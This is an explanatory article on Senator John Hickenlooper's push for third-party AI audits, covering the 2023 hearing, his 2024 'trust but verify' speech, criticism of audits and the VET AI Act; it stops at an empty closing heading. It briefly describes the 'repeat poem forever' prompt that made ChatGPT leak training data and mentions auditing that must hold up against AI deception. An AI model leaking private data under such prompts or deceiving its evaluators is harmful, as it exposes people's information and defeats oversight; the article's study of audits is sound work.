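# John Hickenlooper's "trust but verify" framework and third-party AI audits

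## Hickenlooper's path to AI policy and the September 2023 transparency hearing

John Hickenlooper, a Democratic senator from Colorado, wants third-party audits to check what AI companies claim about their systems. In such an audit, a qualified body independent of the company examines an AI system or the company's claims about it and reports what it finds, roughly as accountants check a company's books. Hickenlooper set out the idea under the slogan "trust but verify" in February 2024 and put it into a bill, the VET AI Act, later that year. When he took up AI policy in 2023, no federal law required such audits of AI systems in general, and the public learned most of what it knew about a new model from the company selling it.

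Hickenlooper came to AI policy from a background in geology, business and government, not technology. According to KRDO, a Colorado television station, he worked as an exploration geologist for Buckhorn Petroleum from 1981 to 1986, opened the Wynkoop Brewing Company in 1988, and served as mayor of Denver from 2003 to 2011 and then as governor until January 2019. He has sat in the Senate since 2021. The brewery was Colorado's first brewpub. The Office of Senator John Hickenlooper writes in *U.S. Senator John Hickenlooper Official Biography* (2022) that his years as a small-business owner taught him the value of collaboration.

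During the 2023–24 Congress, Hickenlooper chaired the Senate Commerce subcommittee responsible for consumer protection, product safety and data security. Republicans then won the Senate majority, and since 2025 he has been the ranking member, or senior Democrat, on the subcommittee that replaced it. A subcommittee chair can draw attention to an issue more easily than change the law. The chair picks the subject of a hearing, invites witnesses, presides, and can send the witnesses written questions, with the answers included in the printed record. The position gives the chair's letters to companies or agencies influence but no legal force. The chair's bills need approval from the full committee, both houses and the president, like any other senator's.

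He also chaired an employment subcommittee of the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, and he held a subcommittee hearing on AI at work on 31 October 2023. According to his office's *Hickenlooper Chairs Senate Hearing on Utilizing Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he predicted at the hearing that AI would in many cases work alongside people rather than replace them, and he called for training open to all workers.

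### NIST's framework and the question of who checks

Much of Hickenlooper's AI work involves the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards and measurement agency in the US Commerce Department. NIST's influence comes from writing guidance and measurement methods that others adopt by choice or because Congress or federal agencies tell them to. It does not regulate companies, so it cannot fine a developer or keep a product off the market.

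In January 2023 NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance to organisations on identifying, measuring and managing the risks of AI. It divides the work into four functions: "govern" (setting policies and lines of responsibility), "map" (identifying the setting in which a system will run and what could go wrong there), "measure" (testing and tracking those risks) and "manage" (deciding what to do with the results). NIST also listed the qualities of a trustworthy system, quoted in the Colorado Times Recorder (2023), including validity, safety, security, transparency, privacy and fairness "with harmful bias managed". These qualities can conflict. For example, a technique that protects privacy may make a system less accurate, and the framework leaves the organisation to decide how to balance the two.

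A company can follow the framework conscientiously and still be the only judge of how well it did. Its staff know the system and can see everything, but they work for the firm that a bad finding would hurt. An independent auditor has less to lose from a bad finding, but needs access to the evidence, which staff already have, and an agreed standard to measure it against, which staff can do without. Financial auditors have both because company law gives them access to the books and accounting rules define how the books should be kept, but in 2023 neither was in place for AI.

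### The letters of 2023

On 19 April 2023 Hickenlooper and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the subcommittee's senior Republican, wrote about the framework to six trade or business associations: BSA (The Software Alliance), the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), the Consumer Technology Association, TechNet, the Business Roundtable and the US Chamber of Commerce (Office of Senator John Hickenlooper, 2023), although Hickenlooper later described this as a letter to tech companies. The senators asked how the associations' members planned to build safe and transparent systems, how the framework fitted their practices, what further help NIST could give, what the members would contribute to NIST's case studies and tutorials, and how best to inform consumers.

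All five questions asked the industry to describe itself. By September, Hickenlooper was telling his subcommittee that the responses showed the framework was helping companies build accountability, transparency and fairness into their products. It may have been, but the evidence was lobbying groups' accounts of their own members, the kind of evidence audits are meant to test.

He sent two more letters in September, both to the White House. On 7 September he and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to the acting National Cyber Director, Kemba Walden, about AI and hacking. They asked whether cybercrime had risen since open-source language models became available, how defenders of critical infrastructure could use AI themselves, and what developers could do in training, testing and deployment to keep their systems from helping attackers (Office of Senator John Hickenlooper, *Hickenlooper,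 Tillis Urge Action on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

On 12 September, Hickenlooper and John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, wrote to Arati Prabhakar, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, about how to tell AI-generated text, images, audio and video from the real thing. Seven leading AI companies had recently made a voluntary promise to the White House to develop a system of watermarks and provenance records (data on where a piece of content came from and how it has changed). In the letter, which appears in the Office of Senator John Hickenlooper's *Hickenlooper, Thune Urge Federal Action on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the senators asked what research the government was funding and how to stop people from removing or counterfeiting the marks. They were already asking for verification, but only of where content came from, not of whether an AI system,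 such as a hospital's diagnostic tool, works as advertised.

### The hearing of 12 September 2023

Later the same day, Hickenlooper opened a two-hour hearing whose official record is the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Two of the four witnesses, Victoria Espinel of BSA and Rob Strayer of ITI, spoke for associations that had received the April letter. The others were Ramayya Krishnan, dean of the Heinz College at Carnegie Mellon University, and Sam Gregory, who runs the human rights organisation WITNESS.

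Espinel, whose trade group's members include Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Salesforce, asked Congress for a binding law, saying that voluntary best practices had moved the debate forward but were not enough. She wanted companies that develop or use AI in high-risk ways to run risk management programmes, carry out an impact assessment every year and certify publicly that they had done both. High-risk uses meant decisions about a person's housing, job, credit, schooling, health care, insurance or access to public places. She said an impact assessment identifies what an AI system could do wrong, estimates how bad the harm would be and documents what the company did about it.

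She also wanted separate duties for developers, who build AI systems, and deployers, who operate them. A software company knows what data it trained a system on, while the bank that buys the system knows who got loans. Neither has all the information, and an auditor who visited only one of them presumably wouldn't either.

In Espinel's scheme, "certify" means that a company assesses itself and then declares that it has done so. In a later written answer to Ted Cruz of Texas, the full committee's senior Republican, she said that internal corporate teams conduct the assessments. One advantage, she wrote, is that they can use information that would be hard to show third parties without raising trade-secret and privacy concerns. This is a real drawback of outside audits but not obviously a decisive one, since financial auditors routinely handle confidential books under a duty not to disclose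 them.

One of Espinel's own examples raises doubts about leaving the work to insiders. She described an algorithm, widely used by hospitals to identify patients needing urgent care, that treated past spending on patients as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients had historically had less access to care, so less had been spent on them, and the algorithm gave them lower risk scores than equally sick white patients. Espinel said an impact assessment could catch such a flaw at the design stage. It might well have, but academic researchers studying the system from outside were the ones who caught it.

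Krishnan testified that leading vendors were unwilling to reveal where their training data came from or how they had trained their models to avoid harmful answers, even as hospitals, recruiters and courts considered using those models. He proposed that Congress require standardised documentation of training data, covering its sources, the developer's rights to use it and the developer's tests for bias. He compared this documentation to a nutrition label and said a trusted third party should be able to verify it, "like audited financial statements".

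Krishnan went further for whole AI systems in high-stakes uses. NIST would write standards for fields such as health care, recruiting and criminal justice, defining what a system is for and how to measure its reliability, with test data sets and controlled test environments to accompany them. An auditor would then have to apply the standards to the system and give assurance before anyone deployed it, and Congress would require a validation report. He compared this to the work of Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical goods for safety.

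Both witnesses wanted a mandatory law and built on NIST's work, but they disagreed about who should judge whether a company had met its obligations. Espinel would have let companies certify themselves, with their reputations and legal exposure at stake if they did so falsely. Krishnan wanted independent evaluators to apply NIST standards. The VET AI Act later combined independent evaluators with NIST standards too, though its guidance is voluntary.

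Krishnan thought a check before deployment would not be enough, because people would keep discovering new weaknesses after the audit. He asked for a national response team to catalogue AI failures, test models and spread fixes. He based the idea on the Computer Emergency Response Team, which the government set up after the Morris worm spread across the early internet in 1988.

Gregory testified about deepfakes, mostly about labelling and provenance. But his written statement also listed third-party auditing among the processes he thought should be mandatory, along with documentation, testing before release and assessments of the effect on human rights. He did not say who the auditors would be or what they would measure. He was more specific about the limits of provenance data, which show how someone made a video but do not prove that it is true. He warned that if viewers treat a credential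 as proof, a state propaganda channel that uses the technology may look more reliable than a citizen journalist who cannot use it. A seal of approval on an AI system could mislead people in much the same way.

Strayer was the most cautious of the four. He told the subcommittee that ITI's members already published "model cards", plain-language sheets on what a model can and cannot do, and he wanted Congress to work out where existing law fell short before adding to it. He opposed any transparency rule that would require companies to hand over source code. He also said that regulators cannot put rules into practice effectively without specific standards for measuring and evaluating models, and Krishnan's plan would likewise need such standards before audits could begin. Krishnan wanted NIST to write them, while Strayer preferred to look to international bodies, which were then drafting a management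 standard for AI. Strayer did, however, back government research into ways of testing and verifying models.

### Thierer's case against mandatory audits

The sharpest criticism of audits came from Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He did not attend the hearing but sent the subcommittee a letter for the record. Thierer (2023) praised NIST's framework for being flexible and voluntary, but opposed making audits a legal requirement. He argued that developers update some systems weekly or even daily, so many audits would be out of date before they were finished, and that each required sign-off would give opponents of AI a chance to block it. He also warned that officials might use audits to interfere with speech on online platforms and that companies might lose trade secrets.

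He also criticized the comparison with accounting, writing that the numbers in a ledger either add up or they don't, whereas nobody has a metric for the scientifically correct amount of privacy, safety or security in an algorithm.

Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another think tank, made a more careful version of this argument in a statement that the Senate Commerce Committee printed in the same record. She accepted that audits can measure how often an algorithm makes errors, but said fairness is different. She gave the example of two shopping sites whose recommendation systems both work perfectly. One matches products to a customer's tastes, while the other also considers the customer's budget. The two may treat poorer customers differently, and no test of correctness will show which is fairer.

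This objection is strong when Congress asks an auditor to declare a system "fair" or "safe" without defining those words. It is much weaker when the auditor checks whether a company trained on the data it says it did, held the rights it claims, or got the error rate it advertises. Those are questions of fact, much like the ones in a financial audit, and they include much of what Krishnan wanted verified. The complaint about speed is harder to answer, because an audit report describes the version the auditor tested, and a law that requires audits has to say how large a change calls for a new test.

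### What Hickenlooper asked for

Hickenlooper's own requests that afternoon were modest. In *Opening Statement As Delivered*, Hickenlooper (2023) called for helping Americans understand what AI can and cannot do, reducing risks to consumers and raising public trust through transparency. He said Congress needed to pass comprehensive data privacy protections, and he pointed to the Thune letter as a step towards federal standards for identifying AI-generated content. He also said that companies had a role in building safe systems that would earn trust over time, and that Congress would set "reasonable rules of the road".

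As chair, Hickenlooper asked Krishnan what rights people have over creative work that AI systems learn from, and what consumers should know before trusting an online service. To the second question, Krishnan answered first that people should be told they are dealing with an AI. Hickenlooper asked Espinel what evidence-based steps her members were taking under the NIST framework, and which transparency measures mattered most. She pointed to impact assessments in both answers. He asked Strayer how to build an oversight and enforcement framework that could hold malicious users accountable. Strayer recommended enforcing existing laws, with lighter duties for small businesses and experimenters. Hickenlooper, a former brewer, remarked that people overlook small business too often.

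A comment by Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, seems to have struck Hickenlooper more than most of the testimony. Young said the government would need far more technical expertise to keep up with AI. Hickenlooper agreed, called the likely cost "a staggering thought", and noted that companies were hiring science graduates straight out of college before the government could. Private auditors are one possible response to that shortage, though he did not make that connection at the time.

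Hickenlooper did not call for outside audits in his opening statement or his questions from the chair, and he did not take up Krishnan's comparison with financial statements. He came close to the issue in a written question to Espinel after the hearing. He noted that some companies had set up internal boards to judge whether their AI systems were safe and ethical, and that these boards consisted mostly of company personnel and might not include independent experts. He asked how a review usually worked and who decided when the engineers and the board disagreed. Espinel replied that designated staff typically review a system first, and that an internal board or similar body may then examine riskier systems more closely and can identify fixes for the engineers to make. She did not say how companies resolve disputes or mention bringing in anyone from outside.

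## The February 2024 "trust but verify" speech and the case for audits

Hickenlooper took up Krishnan's comparison with financial audits about five months after the hearing, in a keynote speech in Boulder on 5 February 2024. He was speaking at the annual conference of Silicon Flatirons, a technology policy centre at the University of Colorado. His office published the text in *Hickenlooper Proposes AI Auditing Standards, Calls for Protecting Consumer Data, Increasing Transparency* (2024). The conference transcript, Silicon Flatirons' *2024 Flagship Conference* (2024), also includes his answers to questions after the speech, which contain some of his most specific remarks on audits.

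Hickenlooper called the framework "Trust, but Verify: A Path to AI's Promise" and told the audience the phrase was a cliché. Ronald Reagan had made it famous in nuclear arms talks with the Soviet Union.

### The three priorities

Hickenlooper said regulation should focus first on transparency and literacy, data privacy, and international coalitions.

On transparency, Hickenlooper wanted people to know when a picture in the news is AI-generated and when an AI system is making a hiring decision about them. He asked for clear labels on images and no more small print, but granted that disclosure alone would not be enough. Blake Reid, a law professor at the university, pointed out that people have always found ways to remove such labels and that AI tools are now good at it. Asked what step two would be if labelling failed, Hickenlooper did not accept that it would fail, since other people were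 using AI to solve the same problem, but he said the fallback would be "user beware". Literacy meant teaching workers and consumers to use AI. He worried about blue-collar workers with no time or money to teach themselves, and about small businesses competing with large ones, but he raised these as questions and did not propose a programme.

His privacy plan was more concrete. He wanted a national law, enforced by the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general, to reduce the unnecessary personal data that companies collect and sell. Americans would know where training data comes from and give real consent to its use, rather than just click through a pop-up window.

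On international coalitions, Hickenlooper wanted the United States to lead in writing norms and technical standards. He wanted Congress to fund NIST's work to align its standards with those of other countries, so that American companies could compete abroad under a single set of consumer protections. He said scammers will find the product with the weakest safeguards, wherever it was built. He did not expect the United States to match the European Union's rules right away, because the Europeans were moving faster and were "not asking our opinion".

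Hickenlooper raised auditing separately, after going through all three priorities. He presented it as a way to find out whether companies were obeying the rules, whatever those rules turned out to be.

### From social media to auditors

Hickenlooper's argument for audits starts with social media. He said Congress had largely let the platforms regulate themselves, and he listed what followed: terrorists who killed after YouTube's recommendations had radicalised them, young people who took their own lives after repeatedly seeing troubling content, and the sexual exploitation of children. Bills to address these harms had languished, he said, and the biggest question about AI was whether to repeat that experience.

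AI companies were now in a similar position. With no US law on AI, many were assessing their own systems for risks such as bias. Hickenlooper credited them for doing so voluntarily, but said the country could not rely on self-reporting alone in the long term. He said qualified third parties should audit generative AI systems, which produce content such as text and images, and verify the companies' claims that they comply with federal law. The work would start with setting criteria for auditors and a path to certifying them, a more modest task than certifying AI systems as safe.

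He argued that such audits would not be unusual, since financial, IT and performance audits had existed for years and the government doesn't take people's word that they are paying their taxes. He also warned of a "race to the bottom" in which companies hire the cheapest auditor to tick off requirements, and said a clear baseline for auditing standards could prevent it. He thought the matter urgent because today's systems might one day become artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He said an unregulated industry "accountable to no one" developing it "should scare us all into action".

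The social media example is a better argument for binding rules than for audits. In the discussion afterwards, Hickenlooper said that social media companies kept sending harmful images to vulnerable teenage girls even after learning that a growing number were killing themselves. If so, the companies already had the facts, and an outsider's report would have helped only if someone had then forced them to act. He seems to have seen this, because he told another questioner that "there has to be an audit with consequences", though he did not say what the consequences would be. In the same answer, he said he liked to call a check before release an "assessment" and a check afterwards an "audit", but that the words were interchangeable.

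He was also undecided about liability. In the speech he asked whether the law should shield AI companies that do too little to prevent harm, and he later said that Congress would have to address Section 230, the 1996 law that protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. An audience member asked whether the user, the model or the company would be responsible if someone used an AI system to make terrorist propaganda. Hickenlooper joked that it would be Elon Musk, then said responsibility would be shared, then said that a useful tool would probably not be liable for malicious use. He said he had not thought through how anyone would prosecute such a case.

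### What the auditor would check against

Hickenlooper wanted auditors to verify compliance with federal law, but he also said that the exact rules for AI were "still being discussed". Auditors could not verify compliance with those rules until Congress passed them.

Hickenlooper noted in the speech that companies using AI already had to obey laws on consumer protection, civil rights, and health and financial privacy. An auditor could therefore, for example, test a bank's lending model for racial discrimination without waiting for Congress. At the conference the day before, Phil Weiser, Colorado's attorney general, said that the Federal Trade Commission had pressed internet businesses in the 1990s to post privacy policies, and that once a company had posted one, state attorneys general could treat a breach as deception. He suggested that a company that published how it used AI would be bound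 in the same way. An auditor would then have written claims to check, though a company could protect itself by promising very little.

Neither approach covers the question that worries people most, which is whether a powerful general-purpose system is safe. Hickenlooper's office admitted this gap within weeks. *Hickenlooper engages experts to develop AI safety legislation* (Nextgov/FCW, 2024) reports that the office sent industry experts and others a questionnaire stating that there were "no clear standards today" for how a third party could test an AI system and show publicly that its developer had built it safely. The questionnaire asked how often audits should happen, whether auditors should see training data or check a company's internal tests, and how standards should differ between the firm that builds a model and the firms that build on it. Hickenlooper wanted the Commerce Department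 to lead the development of voluntary standards. These would give auditors a common measure, but a company could still decline to be audited, which is hard to reconcile with "consequences".

Some researchers think that writing standards too early could do harm. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) argues that efforts to create standards produce a clutter of inconsistent ones that nobody follows, while the technology keeps changing. It proposes a permanent board that would keep revising both the standards and the auditing methods. The objection is to writing standards once and leaving them alone, so Hickenlooper's plan could accommodate it if Congress gave some body the job of updating them.

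Loose vocabulary makes the problem worse, because a company could commission a short test of its chatbot and tell customers that it had passed an audit. In *Assessing AI*, Bogen (2025) warns that people use "auditing", "evaluation", "assurance" and similar terms interchangeably, and that the words may lose their meaning unless the purpose of each exercise is clear. Hickenlooper used such terms interchangeably in Boulder.

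Accounting firms were cautious about what they could promise. Two days after the speech, Axios' *Everybody wants to audit AI, but nobody knows how* (2024) quoted Nicola Morini Bianzino, chief technology officer of the accounting firm EY, who said AI audits might look more like risk management at a bank than like a certifying mark, because "I don't know technically how we would do that". EY stood to make money from AI audits, so the admission carries some weight. KPMG's Laura Newinski described a narrower service, much closer to what an accountant does with a ledger, in which the firm would attest that data sets are accurate and follow certain standards.

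### Who pays and who chooses

In warning about cheap auditors, Hickenlooper assumes that companies would hire their own. A baseline standard would keep out the worst auditors, but a company could still choose the most lenient of those who met it.

His two comparisons, tax audits and financial audits, differ in who chooses and pays the auditor. The Internal Revenue Service, a government agency, decides whom to audit, can demand records and impose penalties, and charges the taxpayer no fee for the audit. A public company hires and pays its own financial auditor, an arrangement that has failed badly. Arthur Andersen approved the energy company Enron's accounts while earning large consulting fees from it, until Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress then created a board to inspect auditors and barred them from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Financial auditing is therefore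 a good model for AI only if AI auditors are supervised too, and the supervision of financial auditors took a long time to build. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* says that every recognised assurance profession developed over decades of hard-won experience, but Hickenlooper said in the same speech that the country could not wait for guardrails.

Hickenlooper had a chance to fill in the details on 12 June 2024, when Jake Sherman of Punchbowl News asked him what kind of third party could oversee AI. "Well, I mean, it's got to be somebody," he replied, and compared self-regulation to letting high school students grade their own papers. The Center for AI Policy's *Hickenlooper on AI Auditing Standards* (2024) reported the exchange approvingly; the group wanted a law requiring third-party audits. The comparison is fair, but it explains only why auditors should be outsiders, not who they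 should be or whether AI companies could choose them.

By 2026 there was a small profession of AI evaluators, and the conflict of interest had become real. In Lost Coast Outpost's *'Evaluators' Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), a reprint of a CalMatters article, California assemblywoman Rebecca Bauer-Kahan notes that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate. Some evaluators had told her they felt they had to be careful because "we want them to let us back in".

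Independence rules do not easily address this kind of pressure. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the Forum's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the conditions cannot stop a company from using future access to pressure evaluators. A longer list of conflicts would easily fix the first problem, but the second is much harder to fix because an evaluator may soften a report even if no one at the company asks.

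Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, describes two further ways an audit can mislead. An evaluator may have helped design the safeguards under review, or may agree to a scope so narrow that it excludes the largest risks, while customers take the favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, wants assessors to disclose their commercial ties, state what they left out and submit to independent quality review. These rules are sensible, even though Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would presumably benefit from them.

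The best response to the problem is to take the choice of auditor away from the company. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each job. Developers would still pay, but an auditor would not lose the next contract for reporting bad news. But the fee scheme is opt-in, so the companies with the most to hide could stay out unless the law or their customers pushed them to join. Evaluators can also protect themselves by not depending on access. In a comment under *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of the safety group Redwood Research writes that losing its official relationships with developers would be a disappointment and "by no means an existential threat".

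### Access, and whether the tests work

AI auditors still had no general right of access in 2024, and developers prefer to decide case by case. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include leading developers, says that third-party assessments can confirm safety claims and add independence and expertise. But it says its members arrange them "where appropriate", which presumably means where the developer considers them appropriate.

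Developers have a real security concern, since an outsider with deep access to a model could leak it or have it stolen. In the Google-supported study *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) propose agreed tiers of access with accompanying security controls. This seems the right kind of answer, because not every auditor needs full access. An auditor can check a published error rate with little more than the ability to run the system, but needs internal records to check how a company trained it.

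Even an auditor with full access needs tests that measure the right thing. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, described an example at the Boulder conference the day before Hickenlooper spoke. Researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever, and it began to print pieces of its training data, including someone's phone number and email address. The researchers could not explain why. Ohm concluded that nobody can know for certain what risks remain in such a model. A clean audit report can't remove that uncertainty.

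The problem remained two years later. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend, and finds little agreement on which risks matter most. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, argue that fixed benchmarks and short-term tests reveal little about how a system performs in the real world or whom it affects. They want evaluation to continue after release and rest on legal standards.

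Badly designed audits can also satisfy the law without changing anything. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), which sets out eight conditions for effective outside assessment, cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. The paper warns that a poor system of assessment could protect AI companies more than the public.

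These are strong objections to treating an audit as proof of safety but weaker objections to having audits, because a company's own tests have the same flaws and fewer people look at them. Ohm himself thought that self-regulation would never be enough, since finding hidden risks takes "more eyes". *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* similarly argues that the companies have excellent testing teams, but no single team can cover systems that about a billion people use in tens of languages.

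There is also some evidence that outside audits can find real problems. Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, tested an assurance framework on working systems, including one in a public agency, and interviewed experts about it. They report early evidence that it works in different kinds of organisation and identifies problems specific to each system. This is encouraging for audits of tools with a defined job, but much less informative about frontier models, which people use for many different tasks. For leading developers, Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance, which would at least show readers of an audit report how thorough the audit was. The lowest level is an audit of a system over a limited period, and the highest is continuous verification designed to hold up even against deception.

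The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examined 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. It identified 179 findings of significant risk, and for 154 of them (86 per cent) it found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. Some companies may have fixed the problem quietly or without crediting the evaluator, so the figure doesn't show that they ignored 86 per cent of the warnings, but the public can't tell which ones they acted on. Governments did little to make up for this. Of 211 adverse findings that could be tracked, 40 had some documented effect on policy, and only one case involved binding action. If Hickenlooper wants audits to have consequences, companies would need a duty to answer each serious finding, and somebody would need the authority to check the answer.

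## The VET AI Act and the effort to write NIST's AI role into law

Hickenlooper's Validation and Evaluation for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Act, or VET AI Act, is much milder than the speech he gave in Boulder. Under the bill, NIST would write voluntary guidelines for evaluating AI systems, and a committee and a study would then examine who is competent to do the evaluating. Hickenlooper said in the speech that an audit needs consequences, but the bill has none for companies that ignore the guidelines.

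### From announcement to S. 2615

Hickenlooper announced the bill on 1 July 2024 without a co-sponsor, and Axios reported that his office was still trying to add some. He introduced it as S. 4769 on 24 July with one co-sponsor, Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it on 31 July. Its *Executive Session* (2024) lists a voice vote, so there is no tally of who was for or against.

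*Hickenlooper AI Bill & Six Other Hick Bills Pass Senate Committee* (2024), from Senator Hickenlooper's office, quoted him as saying that without guardrails or standards "it's the Wild West out there", and announced that the bill was heading for a vote of the full Senate. The Senate never held that vote. Mintz's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024) pointed out that the committee had acted just before the August recess in an election year, which left very little time. Maria Cantwell of Washington, who chaired the committee, formally reported the bill on 18 December, and it died when that Congress ended about two weeks later.

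The December text of the U.S. Senate's *VET Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) shows the committee's amendments. Several were minor. For example, NIST would have to review the guidelines at least every two years instead of "periodically", and the advisory committee would have 20 members instead of 15.

The change to evaluators' qualifications was more serious. The *VET Artificial Intelligence Act*, as Hickenlooper introduced it in the U.S. Senate, would have required NIST to recommend qualifications, licensing and accountability for evaluators, and outside evaluators to meet those recommendations. The Senate committee struck both provisions and left the matter to the advisory committee, which would report much later. It also removed "any negative societal impact" from what a company's own evaluators should look for, but kept it for outside evaluators.

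Another amendment removed NIST's option to publish the guidelines through the AI Safety Institute, which was set up at NIST under President Biden to test AI and develop guidance. Republicans were attacking the institute at the same session, so this may have been a concession to them, but that is a guess.

Hickenlooper and Capito reintroduced the bill on 31 July 2025 as S. 2615. "The horse is already out of the barn when it comes to AI," he said in a statement quoted by MeriTalk. It repeats the amended text, including a reference to the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had renamed the month before. According to PolicyRisk's *VET Artificial Intelligence Act*, Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, became cosponsors in February 2026. Young had worried about the government's lack of technical expertise at the 2023 hearing. LegiScan's *US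 SB2615* lists only one action, the referral to the Commerce Committee on the day of introduction. The bill was still in committee in December 2026, and it will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it before then.

### What NIST would write

The U.S. Senate's *VET Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines two kinds of evaluation. External AI assurance is an independent and impartial evaluation by a "nonaffiliated third party" that follows NIST's guidelines or another voluntary standard. Internal AI assurance is a company's evaluation of its own system, under a reporting structure meant to encourage impartiality and prevent conflicts of interest. The bill also describes internal assurance as "independent", which seems generous and could mislead a customer who saw the word in an advertisement.

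Either kind of evaluation can have two purposes. One is to verify claims about how a system works and how the company tested it, including whether it is fit for its intended use. The other is to look for substantial vulnerabilities and for significant errors in the testing, risk management or governance. Because the bill joins the two purposes with "or", an evaluator could apparently check a single advertised figure and still have carried out external assurance.

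NIST would have a year to write the guidelines with other agencies and industry, and would have to publish at least one draft for public comment. The guidelines would cover consumer privacy, ways to assess and reduce harm to individuals, data set quality, documentation and disclosure to outsiders, and companies' internal governance. NIST would also define common terms for testing and verification, which would help because the terms are now so loose that a company can call almost anything an audit.

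Much of the rest of the bill deals with questions that Hickenlooper's office had asked experts in early 2024. NIST would recommend how a company should decide when to commission an evaluation and how much of the system to evaluate. It would also suggest the minimum information and technical resources to give the evaluator, ways to protect trade secrets, and how to disclose results and document any repairs. The bill leaves these questions to NIST. That is reasonable for technical matters, but whether a company should have to publish a bad result is a political question, and NIST could only offer advice on it.

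The VET AI Act does not mention catastrophic risks by name. An evaluator could treat a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon as a "substantial vulnerability" or a "negative societal impact", and NIST could include such dangers in the guidelines, which must take a system's risks into account. But the only harm on the list of required subjects is harm to individuals, and the bill has no separate provisions for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. NIST could meet every requirement in the bill with guidelines that suit a hiring tool but are of little use for a frontier model.

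### Who counts as independent

An outside evaluator would have to pass four tests:

- It has no common ownership or corporate control with the system's developer or deployer.
- It can demonstrate financial independence from them.
- It employs nobody whom they also employ.
- It is qualified, with expertise in areas including data privacy, security and AI risk management, and knows the type of system it is evaluating.

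The financial test is the hardest to interpret, because the bill doesn't define financial independence and the company under evaluation would normally pay the evaluator. On a strict reading, any fee from the company would disqualify the evaluator. There would then be hardly any external assurance, because the bill provides no other money for evaluations. Hickenlooper can't have intended that, since his model was financial auditors, whose clients pay them. More likely, a normal fee is acceptable and a shareholding is not. The text doesn't settle whether an evaluator could get 60 per cent of its income from one AI developer, and it doesn't say to whom the evaluator would have to demonstrate its independence.

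The employment test covers only people who work for both organisations at once. Like the AI Evaluator Forum's employment check, it does not cover recent jobs or pending job offers.

The advisory committee might fill some of these gaps. It would have up to 20 members, with at least one from each of twelve kinds of organisation, including AI developers, evaluators, consumer groups, civil rights groups and labour organisations. It would study how other fields license or accredit independent checkers, then recommend what qualifications, independence and accountability an AI evaluator should have. The Secretary of Commerce would have to consider the recommendations but not adopt them.

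Meanwhile the Secretary would study whether the assurance industry has enough skilled people, tools and computing power, how well it protects confidential information, and how much demand there is for its work. The study would also cover whether laboratories that NIST already accredits for other kinds of testing could evaluate AI systems.

If everyone used the full time allowed, the bill would run as follows.

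| Time after enactment | What is due |
|---|---|
| 12 months | NIST's guidelines |
| About 15 months | Start of the advisory committee and the industry study |
| About 27 months | Reports from both |
| About 39 months | End of the advisory committee |

This schedule is slow, since the reports would not have been due until about March 2027 even if the first bill had become law in December 2024. The order is also awkward, because NIST would publish its guidelines about 15 months before the advisory committee had to recommend who was qualified to apply them. In the meantime, any firm could offer external assurance and decide for itself whether it passed the four tests. The original bill would have avoided most of this problem by having NIST recommend qualifications in the guidelines themselves.

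### A voluntary audit, step by step

Suppose a company called Aspenline sells speech-to-text software to emergency call centres and advertises that it gets 95 per cent of words right. A state is thinking of buying it but has doubts, so Aspenline commissions an external assurance. Aspenline and an evaluator use NIST's criteria to agree on the scope, and the evaluator asks for the items on NIST's list of minimum information. Aspenline provides a working copy of the software and a description of its training recordings, but withholds the results of its own tests.

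The evaluator runs several thousand recorded calls through the software and finds that the advertised figure is correct as an average. The software gets 97 per cent of words right for nine-tenths of callers but only 77 per cent for the remaining tenth, who have strong foreign accents and hardly appear in the training recordings. The evaluator therefore confirms Aspenline's claim but also reports a serious fault in the product.

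NIST's guidelines would have given the evaluator in this case a recognised method and a published list to cite when Aspenline held something back. But Aspenline had no duty to commission the audit or give access to anything, and it now has no duty to publish the report or fix the fault. It could withhold the report and hire someone else to check only the 95 per cent figure. The bill sets no penalty for any of this. If Aspenline lied about its results, the Federal Trade Commission could pursue it for deception, but the Commission already has that power and would first have to discover the lie.

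The bill's best chance of working is through customers like the state that wanted to buy the software. If enough customers refused to buy without seeing a full report, the guidelines would work much like a requirement. Businesses already ask cloud software companies for independent security reports. This kind of pressure seems less likely to help users of a free chatbot, who have no contract to withhold, or the people whose emergency calls the software gets wrong.

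### Voluntary guidelines or verification

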